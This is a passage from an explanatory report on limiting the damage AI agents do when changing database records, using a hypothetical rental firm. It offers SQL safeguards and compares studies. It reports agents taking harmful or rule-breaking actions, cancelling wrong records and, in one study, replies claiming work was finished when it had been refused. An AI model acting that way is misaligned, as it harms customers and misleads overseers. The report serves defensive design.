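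The study tested models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, plus one with 35 billion that uses about 3 billion at a time. It included no commercial agent and none of the strongest models. Among the four main models, the share of full-access trials that lost original rows ranged from 1.5% to 8.1%, so an operator's choice of model may matter about as much as the choice of database.

The researchers make LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and also sell a commercial product. They disclosed this in advance, noting that their tool would benefit if database restrictions performed well, because it relies on databases' own read-only modes. But they found that least privilege barely protected original rows on PostgreSQL, which does not serve that interest. They also published their program and all the trial records, and reported that four of their seven hypotheses had failed. However, no human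 independently checked the scoring program's results.

### Stronger models

Two other studies tested more capable models but did not vary what the agents were allowed to do. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as coding agents on 716 tasks in sandboxed software projects. After excluding runs in which the model could not do the task or refused it needlessly, the study found a harmful action in 54.7% to 84.7% of the remaining runs. Claude Opus 4.6, the model involved in the PocketOS incident, did best.

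These rates are high partly because every task contained a trap, and 289 tasks included a planted malicious instruction. But 186 tasks had no attacker, only a reasonable request that could be carried out safely or unsafely, such as by applying a small change to a database or resetting the whole database. Models still took a harmful action in 68.3% of runs on these tasks. The rate was highest, at 82.5%, when a file in the project indicated that the requested action would be unsafe.

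Larger models were not much safer. In the Qwen3.5 family, the harmful rate was 78.6% for the 9-billion-parameter model and 73.4% for the 397-billion-parameter model. Kaya and colleagues also saw no clear effect of size in their smaller range of model sizes. This makes it less likely that their results apply only to small models, although SABER counts many harmful actions unrelated to databases, such as leaking passwords. Hu and colleagues also acknowledge that their sandboxes don't fully reproduce the permissions of a real multi-user system.

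*DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to database work. Eight AI systems, two of them built on GPT-5.5, each tried to diagnose and repair 106 faults in running PostgreSQL databases. They fixed the fault in 19.6% of runs and did so safely in 12.4%, so more than a third of the successful repairs did not meet the safety standard. The best system repaired the fault safely in 17.9% of cases, compared with 93.4% for a human database administrator. *DiagDBench* (2026), a later benchmark with 454 test cases, also found that agents perform poorly at such work.

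Repairing a faulty server is much harder than cancelling a booking, and an agent with a few well-designed functions should do better than these figures suggest. Khurdi tested models on routine customer service and IT support tasks and found that better models caused less damage. An 8-billion-parameter model caused damage in 7 of 20 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 caused damage in one task, in 5 of 32 runs, through an ordinary update rather than a deletion.

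Together, these studies show that stronger models still need restraints. They can't show whether banning DELETE is a good restraint, because none of them compared agents that had the command with agents that didn't.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would give the same tasks to agents with four different logins:

| Login | Can delete rows | Can change rows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Any column |
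| 2 | No | Any column |
| 3 | No | Status columns only |
| 4 | No | Only through functions that check each transition |

The first login is the least-privilege one that Kaya and colleagues used on PostgreSQL. The second has the privileges Microsoft's recipe grants on its table, and the fourth is the rental firm's design. The comparison can be run on PostgreSQL, MySQL and MariaDB, which treat DELETE and UPDATE as separate privileges, but not on Cassandra, where one permission covers both.

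Comparing the first two logins would isolate the effect of the ban. If agents mostly give up after a refused DELETE, those using the second login will lose less data. If they switch to another command, as some did after a refused TRUNCATE, they will overwrite rows instead of deleting them. The third and fourth logins would show how much of that damage the database can prevent by restricting updates as well. In half the trials, the prompt should name the status to use instead of deleting, because agents that know about an alternative may behave quite differently from agents that only see an error.

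The scoring would have to distinguish between a deleted row, a row with overwritten details, a row with the wrong status, and a correct status change. The test should also include a repair, in which someone who wasn't told about the agent's mistake tries to find and fix it, for example after a week of ordinary bookings. This would measure the benefit that supporters of soft deletion claim. A fifth group of agents, allowed to delete but with a trigger that saves each row first, would test the main alternative on the same terms.

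The experiment needs many more tasks. Suppose the researchers count only the tasks on which the first two logins differ, and record whether each result favours the ban. If the ban had no effect, five such tasks would all have the same result about 6% of the time, and six would about 3% of the time, so at least six are needed to meet the usual 5% threshold. On PostgreSQL, only 2 of the 12 main tasks led to any loss of original rows under least privilege. At that rate, it would take about 36 tasks to get six that could reveal a difference, and all six would have to favour the ban.

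Each task also needs several runs. In Khurdi's development tests, when a model was capable of causing damage in a task, a single run was clean 80% of the time.

These tests would be inexpensive with small models. Four logins and 36 tasks, with the same number of wordings, models and attempts as before, would require about 5,200 trials. At the original study's average of 26 seconds per trial, they would take about 37 hours on a similar laptop. The researchers' program is free to reuse, though someone would have to write the new tasks and scoring. Testing the strongest commercial models would cost more, but a rental firm is likely to use those models.

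## What an agent can still do wrong by changing a status

Changing a wrong status back restores the row, but it doesn't undo what people did while the status was wrong, a limit that the case for soft deletion leaves out when it assumes an agent's mistakes can be reversed. If an agent wrongly marks a confirmed booking as cancelled, the firm may rent the car to someone else, refund the deposit and tell the customer not to come before anyone corrects the status.

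Telling an agent that an action is reversible can also make it act more readily. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a tool for undoing their actions. Models that had held back when two records fitted a request then acted more often. Twelve models acted after their search had counted a second match, and 11 of them told the user about that match in at most half of the runs in which they acted.

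### Five mistakes in the bookings table

The agent can cancel the wrong booking because it doesn't know that another one fits the request. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tasks, a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, and two reservations have that name. The agent should ask which one the user means. Whether it did so in tasks of this kind depended largely on what the search tool returned:

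| What the search returned | Runs in which 36 earlier models acted | Runs in which the three newest models acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| The first of two, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both records | 20% | 0% |

The newest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, always opened the second record if the tool included it in a count of matches. If the tool returned only the first match and no count, they had no reason to look for another. Zhao and colleagues also examined lookup tools in real use. Among those that limit their results, about two in five don't indicate that more records exist. But nearly all of them have a limit of at least ten records, so they would seldom leave out the second of two.

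A condition that matches too many rows does more damage, as in the firm's August cancellations. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar hypothetical case to demonstrate a method of assessing risks from agents. A developer asks an agent to cancel unpaid bookings more than 90 days old, and the agent omits the condition that they be unpaid. Customers with paid, confirmed bookings receive cancellation notices, a payment program tries to refund completed transactions, and the revenue report is wrong. This requires no attacker and no fault in the other programs, which process the wrong status as they would any other.

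An agent can also overwrite other columns while changing a status. The rental firm's cancellation function prevents this, but many tools let an agent update several fields at once. The agent might set the price of a cancelled booking to zero because the customer no longer has to pay for the car. The firm then can't calculate her late-cancellation fee. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a system that uses a prompted model to authorize an agent's changes, includes instructions to prevent this. If the user wants to change only some fields, the agent must keep the record's current values for the rest, and it must never copy a value from one record into another. These rules are sensible, but a model can fail to follow its instructions.

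An agent can also approve a request that should stay denied. Suppose it denies a car rental because the customer is too young, she complains, and the agent changes "denied" to "confirmed". The row is complete and its status is on the permitted list, so nothing looks wrong until she collects the car. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026), a test of agents on office workflows, found that the most common semantic error was choosing the wrong value from a list. The agent called the right tool and the tool reported success, but the business record was wrong.

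Finally, the agent can reopen a finished record. If a completed rental goes back to "confirmed", the firm may charge the customer again or expect her to collect a car she has already returned. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) reports that models often repeated finished work. In one example, a user's message mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained and included a new work-order number. The agent obtained the certificate again, although it had an accurate checklist that marked that step as done.

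### When someone else has the car

Suppose the manager notices the mistaken August cancellations after three days. By then the firm has promised the cars from 30 of the 240 bookings to other customers. (These numbers are invented too.)

| | Confirmed before the mistake | Requested before the mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car still free | 156 | 54 | 210 |
| Car promised to someone else | 24 | 6 | 30 |

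Staff can restore 210 bookings by looking up the old statuses in the history table. The firm may refuse the six customers who had only requested a car, as it might have done anyway. The other 24 had confirmed bookings, so the firm has to find them other cars or break its promise to someone else. A better backup wouldn't help, since the firm has all the data but not enough cars.

Restoring the 210 bookings also takes work. If the firm emailed those customers to say it had cancelled, some will have rented elsewhere. Staff have to contact each customer before restoring a booking, or the firm will reserve cars for people who aren't coming. A customer whose deposit the firm refunded has to pay it again, and her card may not have enough credit.

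*Always-On Agents* says that payments and messages often can't literally be undone, because they have left the system that made them. Only 27 of the 435 works in its survey offered any way to roll back a change. *Agent libOS* (2026) reviews systems that recover from failures and finds that a local transaction or a log of actions isn't enough for outside effects, which also require measures such as compensating actions or a way to recognise a repeated request. The rental firm, for example, should give each refund a number tied to the original payment. Otherwise, if the agent cancels a booking, staff reopen it and the customer later cancels it herself, the firm could refund her twice.

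### What other programs do with a status

The harm from a wrong status depends on which programs react to it, and some statuses have no effect. A shop that uses coreFORCE, an order-management program, can create any number of order statuses, but the program recognises only completed, deleted and open orders. Coreware's *How do I cancel an order in coreFORCE?* therefore tells staff to delete an order when a customer cancels. This soft deletion flags the order, hides it from the main list, returns any loyalty points the customer spent on it and removes any she earned.

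If staff only set an order's status to "Canceled", the order remains open. According to Coreware's *Deleting Orders and Order Statuses*, the program keeps allocating stock to the order until someone deletes it. The shop may then turn away buyers for goods it has in stock.

An agent with the rule "never delete, mark as cancelled" would make this mistake in coreFORCE. But deleting an order there doesn't refund the customer, so staff have to issue the refund separately. An operator therefore needs to find out what each status does before deciding which ones an agent may set. Coreware lets staff undelete an order, and an operator should test whether this also reverses the changes to stock and points.

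In other systems, changing one record sets off changes in several more. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models in ServiceNow, a platform for managing company IT, with more than 4,000 business rules running in the background. In one example, an agent assigns two laptops or similar assets to an employee. Because the employee now has more than three, one workflow lowers their security clearance. A second workflow then takes away any asset that requires the higher clearance. The agent sees only that its two assignments succeeded. When agents could see a log of every resulting database change, their task success rate rose by as much as seven times.

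An operator needs the same log to reverse such an action, because changing the first record back may trigger a different chain of workflows and leave the employee's clearance wrong.

### Enforcing transitions in the database

Each of these mistakes calls for a different safeguard:

| Problem | Safeguard |
|---|---|
| The agent picks the wrong booking | A lookup that checks a detail the customer knows |
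| The agent acts on outdated information | A check that the booking hasn't changed since the agent read it |
| A condition matches too many bookings | A function for one booking at a time, with a cap per hour |
| The agent overwrites other columns | A function that sets only the status columns |
| The agent approves a denied request | A transition table, and approval by a second person |
| The agent reopens a finished rental | A transition table |
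| The mistake has effects outside the database | A delay, and a compensating action for each transition |

The firm's cancellation function already checks the old status. But the firm will write other functions, and a programmer may forget the check in one of them. It is safer to store the permitted transitions in a table and have a trigger check every change:

```sql
CREATE ROLE booking_staff NOLOGIN;

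CREATE TABLE public.allowed_transition (
  from_status  text NOT NULL,
  to_status    text NOT NULL,
  staff_only   boolean NOT NULL,
  PRIMARY KEY (from_status, to_status)
);

INSERT INTO public.allowed_transition VALUES
  ('requested', 'confirmed', false),
  ('requested', 'denied',    false),
  ('requested', 'cancelled', false),
  ('confirmed', 'cancelled', false),
  ('confirmed', 'completed', true),
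  ('denied',    'requested', true),
  ('cancelled', 'requested', true);

CREATE FUNCTION public.check_transition() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  IF NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM public.allowed_transition
    WHERE from_status = OLD.status
      AND to_status   = NEW.status
      AND (NOT staff_only
           OR pg_has_role(session_user, 'booking_staff', 'MEMBER'))
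  ) THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'Booking % may not change from % to %',
                    OLD.id, OLD.status, NEW.status;
  END IF;
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER check_transition
BEFORE UPDATE ON public.bookings
FOR EACH ROW
WHEN (OLD.status <> NEW.status)
EXECUTE FUNCTION public.check_transition();
```

The firm adds its employees' logins to the `booking_staff` role. The agent's login is not a member, so PostgreSQL rejects any attempt it makes to reopen a booking, whichever function it uses. Nobody, including staff, can change "denied" directly to "confirmed".

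The trigger also blocks the quick repair of the August bookings, which changed their status directly from "cancelled" to "confirmed". Blocking it is useful after three days, because 30 of the cars are no longer free.

A transition table doesn't check whether a permitted change is justified. An agent that is allowed to move a request to "confirmed" can still confirm a rental for a customer who is too young. To prevent this, the function that confirms bookings has to look up the customer's age and compare it with the firm's minimum.

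Zhang and colleagues measured how much difference enforcement makes. Their agents worked through a plan whose steps were marked as to do, blocked, done or cancelled. An episode counted as a success only if the agent carried out every step it should have, and nothing else. With only the conversation to go on, the model Qwen3-235B succeeded in 38% of episodes. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn raised it to 84%. When a program also refused actions that conflicted with the recorded state, success reached 98%.

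The gap was smaller when the model reasoned before each turn, because it then succeeded in 80% of episodes without help. In a separate test on airline customer service, a similar barrier raised the same model's success from 39% to 54%. A smaller model rarely attempted forbidden changes there, so the barrier made no difference.

The barrier depended on accurate records. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the recorded state, at an average of less than one per episode, success fell from 98% to 72%. The rental firm could have the same problem. If a clerk marks the wrong booking as completed, the trigger will refuse the customer's genuine cancellation because the firm's list has no transition out of "completed". An administrator would have to correct the record.

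### One booking, one reason, one version

An agent may read a booking, spend a minute talking to the customer, and then cancel it. If a clerk changes the dates during that minute, the agent acts on outdated information. The firm can prevent this by giving each booking a version code that changes with every update. The agent has to send back the code it read:

```sql
BEGIN;

ALTER TABLE public.bookings
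  ADD COLUMN version uuid NOT NULL DEFAULT gen_random_uuid();

CREATE FUNCTION public.new_version() RETURNS trigger
LANGUAGE plpgsql AS $$
BEGIN
  NEW.version := gen_random_uuid();
  RETURN NEW;
END;
$$;

CREATE TRIGGER new_version
BEFORE UPDATE ON public.bookings
FOR EACH ROW EXECUTE FUNCTION public.new_version();

-- remove the old function, which has no version check
DROP FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, text);

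CREATE FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(
  p_id bigint, p_version uuid, p_reason text)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE plpgsql
SECURITY DEFINER
SET search_path = pg_catalog, pg_temp
AS $$
BEGIN
  UPDATE public.bookings
  SET status            = 'cancelled',
      status_reason     = p_reason,
      status_changed_at = now(),
      status_changed_by = session_user
  WHERE id = p_id
    AND version = p_version
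    AND status IN ('requested', 'confirmed');
  IF NOT FOUND THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION
      'No change made to booking %. Read it again before retrying.',
      p_id;
  END IF;
END;
$$;

REVOKE ALL ON FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, uuid, text)
   FROM PUBLIC;
GRANT EXECUTE ON FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, uuid, text)
   TO booking_agent;
ALTER FUNCTION public.cancel_booking(bigint, uuid, text)
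   OWNER TO booking_status;

COMMIT;
```

If the clerk has changed the booking, its code no longer matches and the function raises an error. The code is random because an agent could guess a simple counter, which would be 1 or 2 for most bookings.

The firm's first version of this function returned "false" when it changed nothing, but an error is safer. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, one model's replies described the work as finished in 70 of 86 cases where the program had refused to do it. When the program reported the refusal to the model in the same turn, none of its replies in 89 cases made that claim.

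The wording of the error message matters too. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* reports that when an update fails, agents may create a new record instead. At the rental firm, this could leave a customer with two bookings.

A version code doesn't help if the agent has read the wrong booking. To guard against this, the firm can use a lookup that checks something the customer knows. Zhao and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated shop by adding a second customer with the same name and postal code as the one making the request. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth.

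Returning both customers reduced these errors, but the agents often revealed one customer's details to the other. The best lookup returned no account until the user gave a matching street address. It prevented every wrong change, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% when there was only one customer. The simulated user always knew the address and told the truth, so a real firm would also need to check the customer's identity.

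The rental firm's agent can currently read every booking. To use such a lookup, the firm would have to replace that access with a search function that requires, for example, the customer's name and pickup date.

### A cap on changes

The new function accepts one booking at a time, but an agent that writes its own SQL can still use a single statement to fetch every booking's version code and call the function on every row in the table. The firm therefore also needs to limit how many bookings an agent can cancel per hour. Before each cancellation, the function can count the agent's cancellations in the history table over the past hour and raise an error if there are already 20.

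This would have stopped the August mistake. The error on the twenty-first booking makes PostgreSQL undo the whole statement, including the first twenty cancellations. The agent could try again in batches of twenty, but it would need about twelve hours to cancel 240 bookings, and someone would probably notice before then. If several copies of the agent run at once, the function has to take a lock before it counts, or two copies might each count nineteen cancellations and both continue.

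A firm sometimes has to cancel many bookings quickly, for example when a storm closes an airport. Staff can do this themselves or raise the agent's cap on cancellations for an hour, as long as the agent can't raise it.

### Soteria

Some rules concern a sequence of actions rather than a single change. An airline agent should check that a passenger hasn't already flown before it cancels the reservation, and a refund should use the amount in the reservation rather than a number the model made up. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai et al., 2026) enforces rules like these in two stages. First the agent writes a plan, and a program called Dafny checks whether any path through it could break a rule. Then, while the agent works, a monitor checks each tool call against the rules and the earlier calls, and blocks any call that would break a rule.

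The researchers tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks involving airline reservations, shop orders, and files and documents. No run broke a rule. Without Soteria, even Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 18% of the airline tasks. Soteria also raised the share of tasks that the model completed without breaking a rule:

| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 with the best alternative | Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria |
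|---|---|---|
| Airline reservations | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Shop orders | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 11.6% | 18.6% |

The monitor is why the agents broke no rules. When their plans were checked but there was no monitor, GPT-5.4 mini still broke a rule in 20% of airline tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash in 42%. The monitor made Gemini safer but not more capable, since Gemini completed 62% of these tasks with or without it.

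Each set of tasks needed between 24 and 41 rules, which took a few hours to write. The researchers corrected some rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so "no violations" means that the agents obeyed the final rules. A business that writes its own rules may overlook some. The planning also costs money. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 80 cents with Soteria and 32 cents without any safeguard.

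The rental firm's version code already enforces a simple rule of this kind when the agent uses a tool that cancels one booking per call, because the agent must read the booking to get the code. But Soteria's example rules would not have prevented the August cancellations, because an agent can read all 240 bookings in the right order and still cancel them for no good reason.

### Asking a person

The firm may want a person to approve some changes. Van hamme and colleagues suggest running an agent's change inside an open transaction and committing it only after someone confirms. The person can then see how many rows it would affect. In PostgreSQL, however, nobody else can change those rows while the transaction is open, which is a problem if the manager is slow to respond. The firm could instead save the proposed change with each booking's version code and apply it after approval. If a booking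 has changed in the meantime, its code won't match the saved one.

The person who asks for a status change should not also approve it. If a clerk asks the agent to reopen a friend's denied request and then approves the change, nobody else has checked it. The database can store the names of the requester and the approver and reject the approval if they match. It has to record the clerk as the requester, because if it recorded the agent's login instead, the names would differ and the clerk's approval would go through. A second agent is a poor substitute for a human approver, since it may misread the request in the same way.

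Salesforce's *SafetyAndGuardrails*, a programming example for agents that delete records, makes the delete action available only after the agent has a record number, the user's confirmation and a check for dependent records. The software enforces this sequence, but the confirmation is weaker than it looks because the agent itself decides whether the user has said yes and sets the variable that records it. The confirmation also comes from the same person who asked for the deletion.

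Approval becomes less reliable the more often people have to give it. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between their earlier and later reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Better code could explain part of this, but *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on agents' permission requests, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

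Some users stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31 reports, including some of those 80, the prompts showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Asking a reviewer about every action can therefore be less safe than asking only about a few important ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a mathematical model in which each question tires the reviewer. The paper does not test the model on people, but its conclusion agrees with the evidence on habit.

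The content of an approval prompt also matters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in commercial products show only a raw command on one line. Some systems instead ask the user to approve a whole plan. A single prompt covering all the August cancellations would show the mistake as clearly as the summary that staff review before a purge.

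The firm could let the agent handle single cancellations without asking, and require approval only for large batches, reopened refusals and refunds above a certain amount. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that approval prompts should also show whether an action is recoverable. An accurate prompt for a cancellation would show that staff can restore the booking only if the car is still free.

### Delays and compensating actions

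Delaying the effects of a status change gives people time to correct a mistake before it affects anyone. When the agent cancels a booking, the database can store the planned refund in a table with the time it is due, such as six o'clock that evening. At that time, a separate program sends the money only if the booking is still cancelled.

The firm can also wait a day after the agent cancels a booking before offering the car to anyone else. Unless the manager had noticed sooner, this would have saved only those of the 30 lost bookings whose cars the firm promised to someone else on the first day. Genuine cancellations would then leave cars idle, which may be too expensive in August. The firm should still email the customer immediately, and can ask her to reply if she didn't cancel and tell her when it will release the car.

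*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends sorting actions beforehand into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit authorization for the last kind. A compensating action is a new action that offsets an earlier one. The rental firm can decide on one for each transition:

| Mistaken transition | Correction to the record | Compensation for the customer |
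|---|---|---|
| requested → confirmed | Cancel the booking | Full refund with no cancellation fee |
| requested → denied | Reopen the request | A new decision and an apology |
| requested → cancelled | Reopen the request | Ask whether she still wants the car |
| confirmed → cancelled | Reopen, then confirm if the car is free | Otherwise another car, or the extra cost of renting elsewhere |
| confirmed → completed | An administrator corrects the status | Reverse any final charge |
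| denied → requested | Deny the request again | Explain the decision |
| cancelled → requested | Cancel the request again | Refund any new payment |

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that makes such corrections automatically. A developer pairs each tool with one that reverses it, such as a tool for booking flights with one for cancelling them. The program logs every tool call. If a call fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it reverses the completed steps, starting with the latest.

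In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The third booking always failed, and the agent then had to cancel the first two. Ordinary agents never managed this in three attempts. The agent with the new program succeeded twice, but it failed all three times with GPT-5.4, a more capable model. The program relied on the model to work out which tools reversed which, and the researchers suspect that the model made things up. The rental firm should write down which tools reverse which itself, as the program also allows.

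Even then, the program would not have caught the August cancellations by itself, because it normally starts when a tool reports an error, and all 240 cancellations succeeded. It also treats a tool without a listed reversal as having no side effects, which Perera and colleagues acknowledge needs more work. Sending an email has no reversal, so the program would ignore it, and the customer would still believe she had no car.
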